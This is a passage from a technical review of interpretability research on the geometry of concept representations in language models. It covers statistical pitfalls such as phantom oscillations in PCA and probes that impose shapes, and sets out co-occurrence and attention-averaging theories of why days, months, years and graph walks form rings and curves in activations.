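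One remedy is to shuffle the day names among the centroids, repeat the whole search, and count how often calendar order appears anywhere. Another is to measure the shortest route through the days in the full activation space, as Gupta and colleagues did, which avoids using planes.

For the days of the week to form a closed loop, their points must be in calendar order, and the gap between the last point and the first must be similar to the other gaps, as it is in Llama 3.1 8B. Order alone isn't enough, because seven points along a horseshoe can also be in calendar order.

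### Waves that PCA finds in smooth data

PCA tends to return wave-like components from any data that change smoothly, even if nothing in the data oscillates. In neuroscience, Shinn named these waves "phantom oscillations" in 2023, and Dyer and Kording discussed the problem later that year in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

A random walk shows how strong the effect is. Take n points in a space of many thousands of dimensions, each a random step away from the one before. The steps are nearly perpendicular, so the squared distance between points i and j is proportional to |i − j|. For these distances, the value of the k-th principal component at point j is proportional to

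cos(πk(j − ½)/n),

and for large n the component's share of the variance is about 6/(π²k²). The first component is half a wave with 61% of the variance, the second is a full wave with 15%, and the third is one and a half waves with 7%.

With θ = π(j − ½)/n, the first component is cos θ and the second is cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so plotting one against the other gives a U-shaped parabola. In a plot of the second and third components, the middle two-thirds of the points trace a closed loop in order, although the walk never returned to an earlier position.

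Statisticians have long called this U the horseshoe effect. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses it in multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that places points on a map so that the distances between them match a given table of distances. When members of the 2005 US House of Representatives were compared by their votes, they fell along a horseshoe. The standard explanation is that only short distances are reliable in such data. Two members who disagree on nearly everything can't get much farther apart, so a long political spectrum has to bend on the map.

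Small misalignments have a similar effect. In an example from *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016), every neuron produces the same bump of activity z(t), but neuron i is shifted by a short time τᵢ. Its activity is then roughly

z(t + τᵢ) ≈ z(t) + τᵢ·z′(t).

PCA finds the bump and its slope as separate components, and together they look like the start of a series of waves.

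A random walk is also a useful baseline for variance figures. Six components captured 95% of the variance of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count centroids, but six components would also capture about 91% of the variance of a long random walk, so the 95% figure is not strong evidence of a special curve. Haiku's ringing is better evidence, because in a random walk with its mean subtracted, similarity that has turned negative stays negative.

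*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, gives two signs of phantom oscillations, which are waves produced by smoothness alone. Each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. It argues that its own networks learned something else, partly because their leading components separate odd from even numbers of protons. Smoothness can't produce an odd–even split, because the split reverses at every step. The same reasoning applies to the waves of period 2 in language models' number activations, although those may only reflect how often each number occurs in text.

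The waves that Karkada and colleagues found in the activations for twentieth-century years have the phantom pattern. The curve still reflects a real similarity between the activations of neighbouring years, but its bends may contain no further information.

The right control is random data that is as smooth as the real activations. Researchers can generate random vectors whose similarity falls off with distance in the sequence as it does in the real activations, run the same analysis on them, and check whether the real curve looks any different. Shuffling the labels is not enough, because it destroys smoothness along with order, so even a random walk would score higher than its shuffled copies.

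The same limit applies to token paths. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) compares the path of a text's word vectors with random reorderings of the same vectors. Reordering keeps the word counts, the covariance and every principal component, so any difference must come from the order of the words. But that difference could still mean only that nearby words have similar vectors.

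### Misleading averages and probes

A centroid can lie where there are no activations. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that expressed different degrees of certainty about a day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and recorded the activation at the full stop. When the prompt was evenly balanced between two days, individual activations lay about 0.2 of a day from the direction of one day or the other, just as they did when the prompt was certain. Averaging all the evenly balanced prompts would give a point between the two days. Uncertainty instead reduced the activations' distance from the centre of the ring by 21–27%.

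The control is to plot individual activations, preferably from prompts that were not used to find the plane. Gupta and colleagues found the weekday plane from 16,879 web excerpts and used it to analyse another 32,799. They also compared phrases about the time of day with phrases such as "very rainy". Both moved the weekday activation around the ring by similar small amounts, so the movement may have little to do with time.

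A probe can create the ring it is supposed to detect. A circular probe is a linear map trained to send each day to its place on a circle. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can send seven centroids to any seven points in a plane, unless the centroids are linearly dependent. It can therefore arrange the days in a perfect heptagon in alphabetical order as well as in calendar order. Dyer and Kording mention that jPCA, a method for detecting rotation, can similarly find it in data that don't rotate.

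Testing a probe on held-out prompts doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe imposed the shape. Once a probe can tell the seven days apart, a new prompt about Monday will land wherever the probe has learned to put Monday. A stricter test is to train the probe on six days and see whether the seventh falls into the remaining gap. Researchers can also train a probe on a scrambled week, in which, for example, every Monday prompt gets Thursday's place, and compare its fit with that of the real order. Shuffling the labels separately for each prompt is a weaker control, because it tests only whether activations identify the day.

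### Fitting rival shapes to the same activations

A more systematic approach is to fit several shapes to the same activations and compare them. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for this, which they call SMDS. It has four steps:

1. Give each activation a numerical label y, such as a date expressed as a fraction of the year.
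2. Choose a shape by stating how far apart any two labels should be. For labels a gap δ apart, a line has distance δ. A circle has distance 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)), which brings December back to January. Separate clusters have distance 0 for equal labels and 1 for all others.
3. Use ordinary multidimensional scaling to turn these distances into ideal points in three dimensions, then fit a linear map W from activations to ideal points by regression.
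4. Apply W to activations left out of the fit, and measure the error in their distances:

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance that the proposed shape requires. This error is called stress, and Tiblias and colleagues report it as −log S, so a higher score means a better fit. They also tried semicircles and versions of the line and semicircle with logarithmic spacing.

Their prompts described three people doing the same thing at different times, such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and then asked a question whose answer was one of the names. The label was the date or time given for the correct person. The main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The researchers also tested the base versions of all three, as well as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

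The table gives scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B at the end of the prompt. The last column comes from a separate run in which the researchers shuffled the labels and refitted the winning shape.

| Question | Best shape | Its score | Straight line | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose date came first? | Circle | 2.27 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Whose date is in spring? | Clusters | 6.85 | 6.31 | 1.00 |
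| Whose activity ends first? | Logarithmic line | 2.94 | 1.87 | 0.51 |
| Who does it most often? | Logarithmic line | 3.57 | 1.81 | 0.52 |
| Who is oldest? (born on the day of a historical event) | Semicircle | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Who did it last, given the time now? | Circle | 1.21 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Who does it in the morning? | Clusters | 6.98 | 6.45 | 0.96 |

The best-fitting shapes were mostly the same across model families and sizes. In a further test with cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map or a cylinder in all three main models.

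The shape also changed with the question. At the date token, the activations formed a circle. At the end of the prompt, they still formed a circle if the question asked whose date came first, but formed clusters if it asked about a season or about warm and cold months. The arrangement was clearest at the date token in the early layers and noisier at later tokens. Activations for clock times formed a circle at the time token but no clear shape at the end of the prompt.

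The clock-time score of 1.21 shows why a baseline matters. By a simple calculation, a random cloud of points in three dimensions, scaled to the best possible size, would score about 1.17 against the circle. The circle was the best match only because every other shape fitted even worse.

The result for dates is more convincing because there are 365 possible labels, too many for a linear map to fit each one to its own place. Even so, the circle had only a small lead, with a stress of about 0.10 compared with 0.16 for the line, and the semicircle's score was even closer to the circle's. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid arrangements at once. A single curve that bends through many dimensions would also explain the close scores, since different projections of it can resemble different shapes.

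In ordinary cross-validation, the best shape was usually not significantly better than the next one to three shapes. When the researchers resampled the data 500 times, one shape was significantly better than the others for every task except the one about warm and cold months. This shows that the ranking is stable for these prompts, but the resamplings all reuse the same data, so they are not independent experiments, and enough of them can make a tiny difference significant.

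The cluster results are the weakest evidence about shape. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that two clusters fit any arrangement, and every shape except the circle tied exactly on warm and cold months. With four seasons, a linear map that separates the groups can still put them almost anywhere, which explains why a line scored 6.31. Tiblias and colleagues also warn that their labels for durations and frequencies are logarithmically spaced, so the logarithmic lines may partly reflect the choice of examples.

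To test whether the model uses what SMDS finds, they added random noise to the first-layer activation at the end of each date or time in Llama 3.2 3B:

x′ = x + W⁻¹ε,

where ε is noise in the low-dimensional space and W⁻¹ carries it back into the activation. On the questions about earliest dates, seasons and parts of the day, accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when the noise affected only two dimensions. Noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

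This is good evidence that the subspace carries information the model depends on, but not that the model depends on the circle. Noise would reduce accuracy even if the dates were scattered through the subspace in no order. Random subspaces are also a weak comparison, because most contain little of the variation among activations. W⁻¹ can also stretch the noise, so the comparison is fair only if both kinds of noise are equally large in activation space.

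### Circularity scores and Fourier peaks

SMDS needs a proposed shape, while a circularity score only looks for waves in the principal components. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used one to sort small networks trained to add numbers modulo p = 59. If a component has the values v₀, v₁, …, vₚ₋₁ for the numbers 0 to p − 1, its score is

max over k of 2·|Σ vⱼe^(2πijk/p)|² / (p·Σvⱼ²).

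A component's circularity is the share of it that a single wave can account for. A network's circularity is the average over its first four components, and it equals 100% if each of them is a pure wave. Zhong and colleagues called a network circular if it scored at least 99.5%. Of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task perfectly, 34% met this threshold, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the non-circular networks arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted three-dimensional curve.

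The cut-off is strict, but smooth noise can pass it. An ordinary random walk would score about 0.81, and a high-dimensional walk that returns to its starting point would score close to 1. The score also treats each component separately, so four waves of different frequencies would score 1 even though no two of them form a circle. Smooth noise does not explain the circles in Zhong and colleagues' networks. On one of them, each number was 17/59 of a turn, or about 104°, from the next, whereas smooth noise would place neighbouring numbers close together.

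Even a genuine circle doesn't show which computation a network performs. Two of the networks had circularity of about 99.8% but worked differently. One added the angles of the two numbers, like a clock. The other averaged the two points and used the direction of their midpoint, which works badly when the points are on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues told the networks apart by how their outputs responded to the inputs.

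The basic null test for a Fourier peak is a permutation test. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) applies it to a model's performance over time, but the same procedure works for activations. The test shuffles the values many times, computes the strength of every frequency each time, and accepts a real peak only if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled strengths at that frequency. A sequence of 1,000 values has about 500 frequencies, so about 25 would pass by chance. Comparing the highest real peak with the highest peak in each shuffled copy avoids this problem.

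Even a peak that passes may not reflect usable structure, as with the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained. They proved that without any peak at the matching period or its overtones, a linear probe can't beat chance at predicting a number's remainder. Their proof that a strong peak isn't enough uses a simple construction. Split each number into its last digit r and the remaining digits m, and place it on a line at

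e = A·r + B·m.

The average position for each last digit depends on A, so the strength of the period-10 peak does too, whatever the value of B. The numbers form ten separate groups when B is zero, but when B is large the groups interleave and a linear probe does little better than chance. Fu and colleagues' retraining with randomised numbers is a much stronger control than a permutation because it leaves unchanged how often each number occurs.

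### Loops without a projection

Persistent homology finds loops using only the distances between points. It joins all points closer than some threshold, fills in every triangle whose three sides are joined, and gradually raises the threshold. For a regular heptagon of radius 1, a loop appears at a threshold of 0.87, when neighbours join, and lasts until 1.95, when triangles fill it. A loop that lasts this long is unlikely to be noise. The method works without projecting the points onto a plane or labelling them, but without labels it can't show whether points for the days of the week are in calendar order, so that requires a separate check. Tiblias and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically applied related topology-preserving methods to language-model representations.

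A method can also miss a real shape, so it helps to test it on artificial data that contains known shapes. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Structuring Sparsity* before applying their method to vision models. They added circles, spheres and other shapes together and tried to recover each one. Dictionaries that group their vectors into blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, while a standard sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. Failing to find a ring with a standard sparse autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that no ring exists.

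### What each measure can establish

None of the measures below tests whether a model uses the shape.

| Measure | What a good score supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar order around a loop | Activations reflect the calendar's order | A horseshoe, or a search through many planes |
| Variance in the first few components | The centroids occupy few dimensions | A random walk |
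| SMDS stress | Some linear projection has the proposed shape | A few well-separated clusters |
| Circularity | Each leading component is close to a single wave | Smooth noise around a closed loop |
| Fourier peak | Average activations differ between remainders | Uneven number frequencies in text |
| Long-lasting loop in persistent homology | The points surround a hole | A loop in the wrong order |
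| Separability and mixture indices | A feature doesn't split into simpler parts | A feature unrelated to the concept of interest |
| Dirichlet energy | Linked words have similar activations | All activations bunching together, unless standardised |
| Low curvature | Successive steps point in similar directions | Slowly changing context or a repeated template |

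## Why co-occurrence produces rings, curves and graph shapes

PCA returns waves for any activations whose similarity fades smoothly along a sequence. This does not explain why the activations for January and February, or for 1950 and 1951, are similar. Karkada and colleagues trace the similarity to the training text, where words for nearby times tend to appear near each other. They prove their theory for word embeddings and compare its predictions with language models.

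### From word counts to vectors

Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector. The best-known method, word2vec, reads through a text, moves the vectors of words that occur near each other closer together, and pushes unrelated words apart. What it learns depends only on how often each pair of words occurs together. Common words occur near almost everything, so the theory uses a normalised table:

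Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words i and j close together, and PᵢPⱼ is the probability expected if the words occurred independently. M lies between −2 and 2, and is zero when a pair co-occurs as often as chance predicts. A pair that co-occurs twice as often as chance predicts scores 0.67.

Training then roughly amounts to finding vectors whose dot products reproduce the table. A vocabulary of 25,000 words needs far more numbers than an embedding can store, so the embedding keeps the table's strongest patterns, which are its top eigenvectors. An eigenvector v assigns one number to each word, and multiplying it by the table only rescales it:

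Mv = λv.

The size of the eigenvalue λ measures how much of the table its eigenvector v accounts for. Word i's coordinate along the corresponding component of the embedding is v(i)·√|λ|, so the table's eigenvectors determine how the words are arranged.

### Seven weekdays

The theory's main assumption is a symmetry. The co-occurrence of two weekdays should depend only on the number of days between them, so Monday relates to Tuesday just as Friday relates to Saturday. Suppose the table has the value 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for days one apart, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Its first two rows, with columns from Monday to Sunday, are

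Monday: 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5

Tuesday: 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2.

Each row is the previous one shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines. To see why, number the days from 0 to 6, let θ = 360°/7, and give day j the value cos(mθj), where m is the number of times the wave goes round in a week. When the matrix multiplies this pattern, the two days g steps away from day j contribute

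c_g·[cos(mθ(j + g)) + cos(mθ(j − g))] = 2c_g·cos(mθg)·cos(mθj),

where c_g is the similarity at gap g. Every term contains the original value cos(mθj), so the matrix only rescales the pattern, by

λₘ = c₀ + 2c₁cos(mθ) + 2c₂cos(2mθ) + 2c₃cos(3mθ).

The sine with the same m has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs.

| Times round in a week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring |
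|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same value for every day) | 2.60 | removed |
| 1 (cosine and sine) | 1.35 each | 61.6% |
| 2 (cosine and sine) | 0.54 each | 24.6% |
| 3 (cosine and sine) | 0.30 each | 13.8% |

PCA subtracts the mean, which removes the constant pattern. The first two components are then the cosine and sine that complete one cycle over the week, and plotting one against the other puts the days at the corners of a regular heptagon in calendar order. The other components hold the remaining 38% of the variance and bend this ring into further dimensions.

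The days appear in calendar order because similarity falls as the gap between them grows, which favours slow waves over fast ones. Symmetry alone would not produce this order. If the similarities were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at gaps of one, two and three days, the matrix would still be circulant, but the largest pair of eigenvalues, 1.22 each, would belong to the wave that completes two cycles a week, and the leading plane would show the days out of calendar order.

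In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months does depend mainly on the interval between them, and it falls off roughly exponentially. The exception is a month's co-occurrence with itself, which doesn't fit the curve. That makes little difference, because changing c₀ adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves their order alone. For an exponential fall-off on a loop, Karkada and colleagues derive the variance of the wave that goes round n times. It is proportional to

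1 / (1 + π²σ²n²),

where σ measures how slowly similarity fades, on a scale where the whole year has length 2. The second wave is therefore weaker than the first but not negligible. Adding one of its components as a third dimension turns the flat ring of months into a saddle, like a Pringles crisp. That accounts for the bend that Modell and colleagues found in the calendar loops.

### Why the curve of years is open and rippled

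Years have a first and a last member, so the rows of their table no longer wrap round. The eigenvectors are still waves if similarity fades exponentially, but a whole number of cycles no longer has to fit into the sequence. With the first year at x = −1 and the last at x = 1, the first principal component is proportional to sin(kx), where

k = π − arctan(σk).

The solution always lies between π/2 and π, so the wave completes between half a cycle and a full one. It peaks before the last year and then turns back.

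How far the ends of the curve turn back depends on how quickly similarity fades. If similarity within a century falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every ten years, σ is 0.2 and k is 2.65. The first component then drops to 47% of its maximum size at each end of the century, and the ends of the curve curl towards each other, leaving a gap less than half the loop's width. If similarity takes fifty years to fall by the same factor, the component drops only to 90% at each end and the plot looks like a horseshoe. This curling may be why twentieth-century years looked like a ring in a two-dimensional plot of GPT-2's features.

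Later components are faster waves, and their variance is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²k²).

These are the ripples.

PCA of a random walk gives almost the same series of waves, which is a reason to suspect that the waves are an artifact of the method. The co-occurrence theory doesn't remove that reason, because it relies on the same mathematics. But it does explain where the smooth similarity comes from, and it predicts the frequencies and relative strengths of the waves from word counts, which don't depend on PCA.

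It also explains how a linear probe can read a date or year from a curve made of waves. Position along the sequence can be written as a sum of waves, and the probe adds up as many of them as are available. When position is counted from a fixed starting point around a loop of many evenly spaced words, the slowest pair of waves accounts for 61% of the variance in position and the ten slowest pairs for 94%. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's squared error shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the number of components, provided slower waves are stronger.

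### Comparing the theory with real models

For the main tests, Karkada and colleagues built word embeddings from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles containing 2.7 billion words. They fitted the exponential curve to the co-occurrence of months and of years from 1700 to 2020, computed the predicted shapes, and compared them with the word embeddings and with activations from Gemma 2 2B.

The waves had the predicted frequencies and relative strengths in the word embeddings, and the plots for Gemma look similar. The predicted overall size was usually wrong because the simplest version of the proof assumes that the co-occurrence table has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. A second version drops this assumption and gives the same waves, but it requires the table for the entire vocabulary, not just for the months.

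Some features of the activations don't fit the theory. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years relate to neighbouring years differently than other years do. In Gemma, years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have unusually similar activations. Gemma's tokenizer splits a year into single digits, which the theory doesn't take into account.

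The argument also applies to maps. If the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between them, the leading components should vary slowly across the country. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma all showed this pattern for the 48 contiguous states. This test is looser than the others because the researchers chose the decay rate by eye. They also left out Gemma's first component, which mostly separated two-token state names from the rest.

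### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

In a more demanding test, Karkada and colleagues removed the statistics that seem to produce the ring. They set every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared together no more often than chance, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a ring in calendar order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted values.

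The information survives in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. To model this, Karkada and colleagues let each word's frequency rise and fall with the time of year around a peak date tᵢ. If words occur independently once the date is fixed, then

P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the time between the two peaks. The symmetry that the theory first assumed now follows from the seasons.

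Suppose every word's frequency follows a yearly wave, 80% above its average at the peak and 80% below it six months later. Two words with the same peak then co-occur 32% more often than chance, words with peaks three months apart co-occur at the chance rate, and words with opposite peaks co-occur 32% less often. If 1,000 such words are spread evenly over the year and the table records these deviations from chance, its two leading eigenvalues are about 160 each. The block of entries for pairs of months has a largest eigenvalue of only 1.9, so deleting it barely changes the leading eigenvectors, which determine the months' positions.

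The ring appears partly because the embedding compresses the co-occurrence table. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the whole table, including the zeros, and the ring would disappear. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words mainly keeps patterns that many words share.

The researchers then tried small tables containing just the months and a few helper words, again with no co-occurrence between months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. This failure is a useful control because it shows that the calculation doesn't order the months with just any helper words. The error shrank as the researchers added helper words, and it shrank faster with seasonal words than with words picked at random.

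This is strong evidence about word embeddings but weaker evidence about language models, because the researchers only edited a table of counts, whereas Fu and colleagues, in their work on numbers, retrained a model on edited text. Gemma's representations of the months also become more circular from layer to layer once the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, and a theory with one fixed vector per word can't describe that change.

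### Months in a crowded space

Word2vec aims directly at reproducing co-occurrence, so it is no great surprise that it does so. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, asked why a nonlinear network with a different goal would arrange months in the same way. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The network squeezed this list into m numbers and rebuilt it as

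x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where column i of W is the vector for word i, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

With fewer dimensions than words, the vectors have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. When "December" is present, it adds some signal to every word whose vector overlaps with its own. Elhage and colleagues had mostly treated this interference as noise, which the network suppresses by keeping overlaps small and using the ReLU to cut off what remains. Prieto and colleagues point out that interference helps when words tend to occur together. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so its signal helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly reconstruct it.

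A network can rely heavily on this effect. For example, the network could hardly rebuild the word "Beatles" from that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles".

The months formed a ring in the raw word lists and in the vectors of a network with 1,000 dimensions. Whether such a ring persists depends on the number of dimensions. On artificial data with twelve features correlated in a cycle, the network formed a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed the features in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the interference. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. In the Wikipedia networks, the months also lost their ring as the number of dimensions grew, while the first ten Roman numerals kept their order up to a larger number of dimensions.

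Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favors sharing correlated directions instead. Suppressing interference requires a vector of length about 1 for every word, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words, or 10,000 here. Sharing correlated directions requires a total of only about m, or 1,000. Consistent with this, networks trained with weight decay kept related words in clusters at sizes where other networks had begun to lose those clusters. This evidence is about clusters of related words, not the month ring itself.

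This work gives a reason why limited space and ordinary training penalties favour the co-occurrence geometry. It also shows that rings can arise another way. In a network trained on modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once, so the inputs have no correlations, but the numbers still form circles. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features, because the network calculates with the sine and cosine of each number. In a second example, a network learned to give the direction from one US city to another, and its city vectors contained a map.

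The researchers kept only the value-coding directions and replaced the rest, over 90% of the dimensions, with their average. Accuracy stayed at 94% for addition and 93% for the cities. When they removed the value-coding directions instead, accuracy fell to 3% and 22%. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like this case than like the months, since the model has to compute them. So a ring in a language model doesn't prove that co-occurrence produced it.

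### Distance along the curve

Both of these accounts begin with statistics and derive a shape. Modell and colleagues begin with a concept, such as dates with a number of days between them, and ask what the resulting curve's length means. Their extra assumption is that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends on the distance d between them through a smooth function g:

cosine similarity = g(d²), with g falling as d² grows from zero.

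For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two points is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For small d, this is approximately −2g′(0)·d², so the distance between the vectors is d multiplied by a constant. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem:

length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

The curve may twist in any way, but dates the same number of days apart must be the same distance apart along it.

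Modell and colleagues estimated distances along the curve by adding up steps between neighbouring points. For the 365 dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, these distances correlated with days apart at 0.97. The evidence was weaker for colours arranged by hue. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lay in almost perfect order, but recent years were farther apart than early ones. The distances fitted the scale log(2019 − year) with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910.

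The researchers chose the logarithmic scale, which uses 2019 as the year of GPT-2's release, after the ordinary scale had failed, so it needs testing on other models. Karkada and colleagues assume a symmetry in which a gap of ten years means the same at any date. If the logarithmic scale is confirmed, that symmetry would be only a rough description of how GPT-2 represents years.

The two theories also differ at very small gaps. An exponential fall-off has a sharp peak, near which similarity drops in proportion to d rather than d², and the theorem doesn't apply to such a fall-off. Keeping only the first few waves rounds off the peak. This fits what Modell and colleagues found, since they generally had to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions before distances along the curve matched distances in the concept.

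They also suggest a purpose for the bends. The next layer can easily compute weighted sums of an activation's coordinates. On a gentle arc, these sums give little more than the value itself, but on a curve that winds through more dimensions, they can also give the value's square, cube and other functions. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the co-occurrence theory predicts bends even without this benefit.

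### The smoothest patterns on a graph

A prompt that walks through a graph also creates co-occurrences, because successive words are always neighbours in the graph. Park and colleagues saw the words' activations take on the graph's shape. Co-occurrence counts from the training text cannot explain this, because the relations between the words are new, but the mathematics is nearly the same for co-occurrences within the prompt.

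Park and colleagues think the model minimises Dirichlet energy. Without constraints, this energy would fall to zero, with every word given the same value. In their proof, they therefore look for a sequence of patterns. Each has length 1, is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and has the lowest energy that these conditions allow. The first pattern is constant, and PCA removes it. The next ones are the smoothest ways for a value to vary over the graph.

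On a ring of ten nodes, these patterns are again sines and cosines. A wave that goes round m times has energy

2 − 2cos(36°·m),

which is 0.38 for m = 1 and 1.38 for m = 2. The two smoothest patterns are therefore the cosine and sine that go round once, and together they draw the ring.

This describes the result without saying how a transformer gets there, since no part of the network calculates the energy. Averaging over neighbours is a more concrete mechanism. Suppose each word starts with a random vector and then adds the average of its two neighbours' vectors:

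x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ½(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁).

This averaging multiplies a wave that goes round m times by 1 + cos(36°·m), by the same cosine identity as for the weekdays. The multiplier equals 2 minus half the wave's energy, so the averaging strengthens exactly the patterns with low energy.

| Times round the ring | Energy | Multiplier | Share of variance at the start | After 1 round of averaging | After 5 rounds |
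|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.81 | 22% | 60% | 96% |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 22% | 31% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.62 | 0.69 | 22% | 9% | 0% |
| 4 | 3.62 | 0.19 | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The dot products show the link with co-occurrence. If the starting vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, then after one round a word has a dot product of 1.5 with itself, 1 with its neighbours, 0.25 with words two steps away and 0 with all others. The table of these dot products is circulant, and its values fall with distance, as in the weekday table.

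In ICLR Blogposts, Arditi tried the same rule on the four-by-four grid. The 16 starting vectors were random, with 4,096 dimensions each, and PCA showed no structure in them. After one round of averaging, PCA showed a clear grid. In a real model, the averaging could come from attention heads that copy information from the previous token, which in a walk is always a neighbour.

One round is too simple to be a full explanation. Attention heads transform what they copy instead of adding it unchanged. These heads also work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens.

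### Convergence over context and layers

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a fuller theory, which covers many layers and a growing prompt. They study a simplified transformer whose attention weights are given in advance instead of computed from the activations. They assume that each layer's attention is a mixture of four types:

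- attention to earlier occurrences of the same word
- attention to the word's neighbours in the graph
- attention to all words
- attention to the first token of the prompt, a habit common among attention heads.

For all but the last type, attention must spread over the eligible words roughly in proportion to how often they have occurred, without favouring the beginning of the prompt.

The first part of the proof shows that all activations of the same word in a given layer approach a single vector as the context grows. Early in a walk, a word may have appeared next to only one of its neighbours, so its activation depends on the particular route taken. As the walk continues, the frequencies stabilise. At position k in the prompt, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√k, apart from a slowly growing factor. This gives a reason why the grid appears late.

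The second part follows these vectors through the layers. If z(x) is the vector for word x, one layer of attention changes it to

z′(x) = a·z(x) + b·(weighted average over x's neighbours) + a term that is the same for every word,

where a and b are the shares of attention that go to the same word and to its neighbours. The common term moves all the words together, so PCA ignores it. What remains is the averaging rule again, repeated at every layer. Yang and colleagues prove that with a long enough prompt and enough layers, the rough patterns become negligible compared with the smooth ones. MLPs don't prevent this, provided they don't amplify the rough patterns too much relative to the smooth ones.

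Real transformers also add each layer's output to the existing vector, which slows the process. On the ten-node ring with a and b both one half, a layer without this addition strengthens the slowest wave relative to the next slowest by a factor of 1.38. Adding the old vector back reduces the factor to 1.15, but it still compounds from layer to layer.

For a grid walk of about 2,500 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the predicted patterns closely matched the first two principal components. The theory also explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. Across Llama's layers, after adjusting for overall size, the energy shrank in the rough patterns and grew in the two smoothest ones.

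Yang and colleagues' explanation for the grid's cramped border is less convincing, because averaging over neighbours cramps the border even when all neighbours count equally. Park and colleagues had attributed the cramping to the walk's more frequent visits to the middle. Yang and colleagues argue that the more basic cause is attention, which gives frequent neighbours more weight and so changes the graph that the model in effect averages over. But in a direct calculation for the four-by-four grid, the outer gaps are 38% narrower than the middle ones with equal weights and only 22–27% narrower with the frequency weights, so the weighting reduces the distortion.

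### Assumptions and predictions

The theory depends on its assumption about attention. Yang and colleagues report that this assumption covers more than 70% of the attention in Llama 3.1 8B. That figure counts attention to the same word, to neighbours and to the first token, but not the catch-all type, which would fit anything. Evenly spread attention would give a much lower figure on a sixteen-word grid, where a word and its neighbours make up about a quarter of the tokens. However, attention to the first token doesn't help arrange the words, so the total doesn't show how much of the attention builds the shape. The theory also doesn't explain why trained models attend in this way, which the researchers leave for future work.

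Their new prediction is that models should tolerate errors in the walk. A jump to a random word adds a rough pattern, which the averaging should gradually remove. They gave Llama 3.1 8B walks with a 1% chance of such a jump at every step, or about five jumps in 500 tokens. With a long enough context, the model's own predictions almost always followed the true edges, even though the errors in the prompt continued at the same rate. This result matches the prediction but doesn't single out this theory, because a model that simply recalled the most frequent successors of each word would also ignore rare errors.

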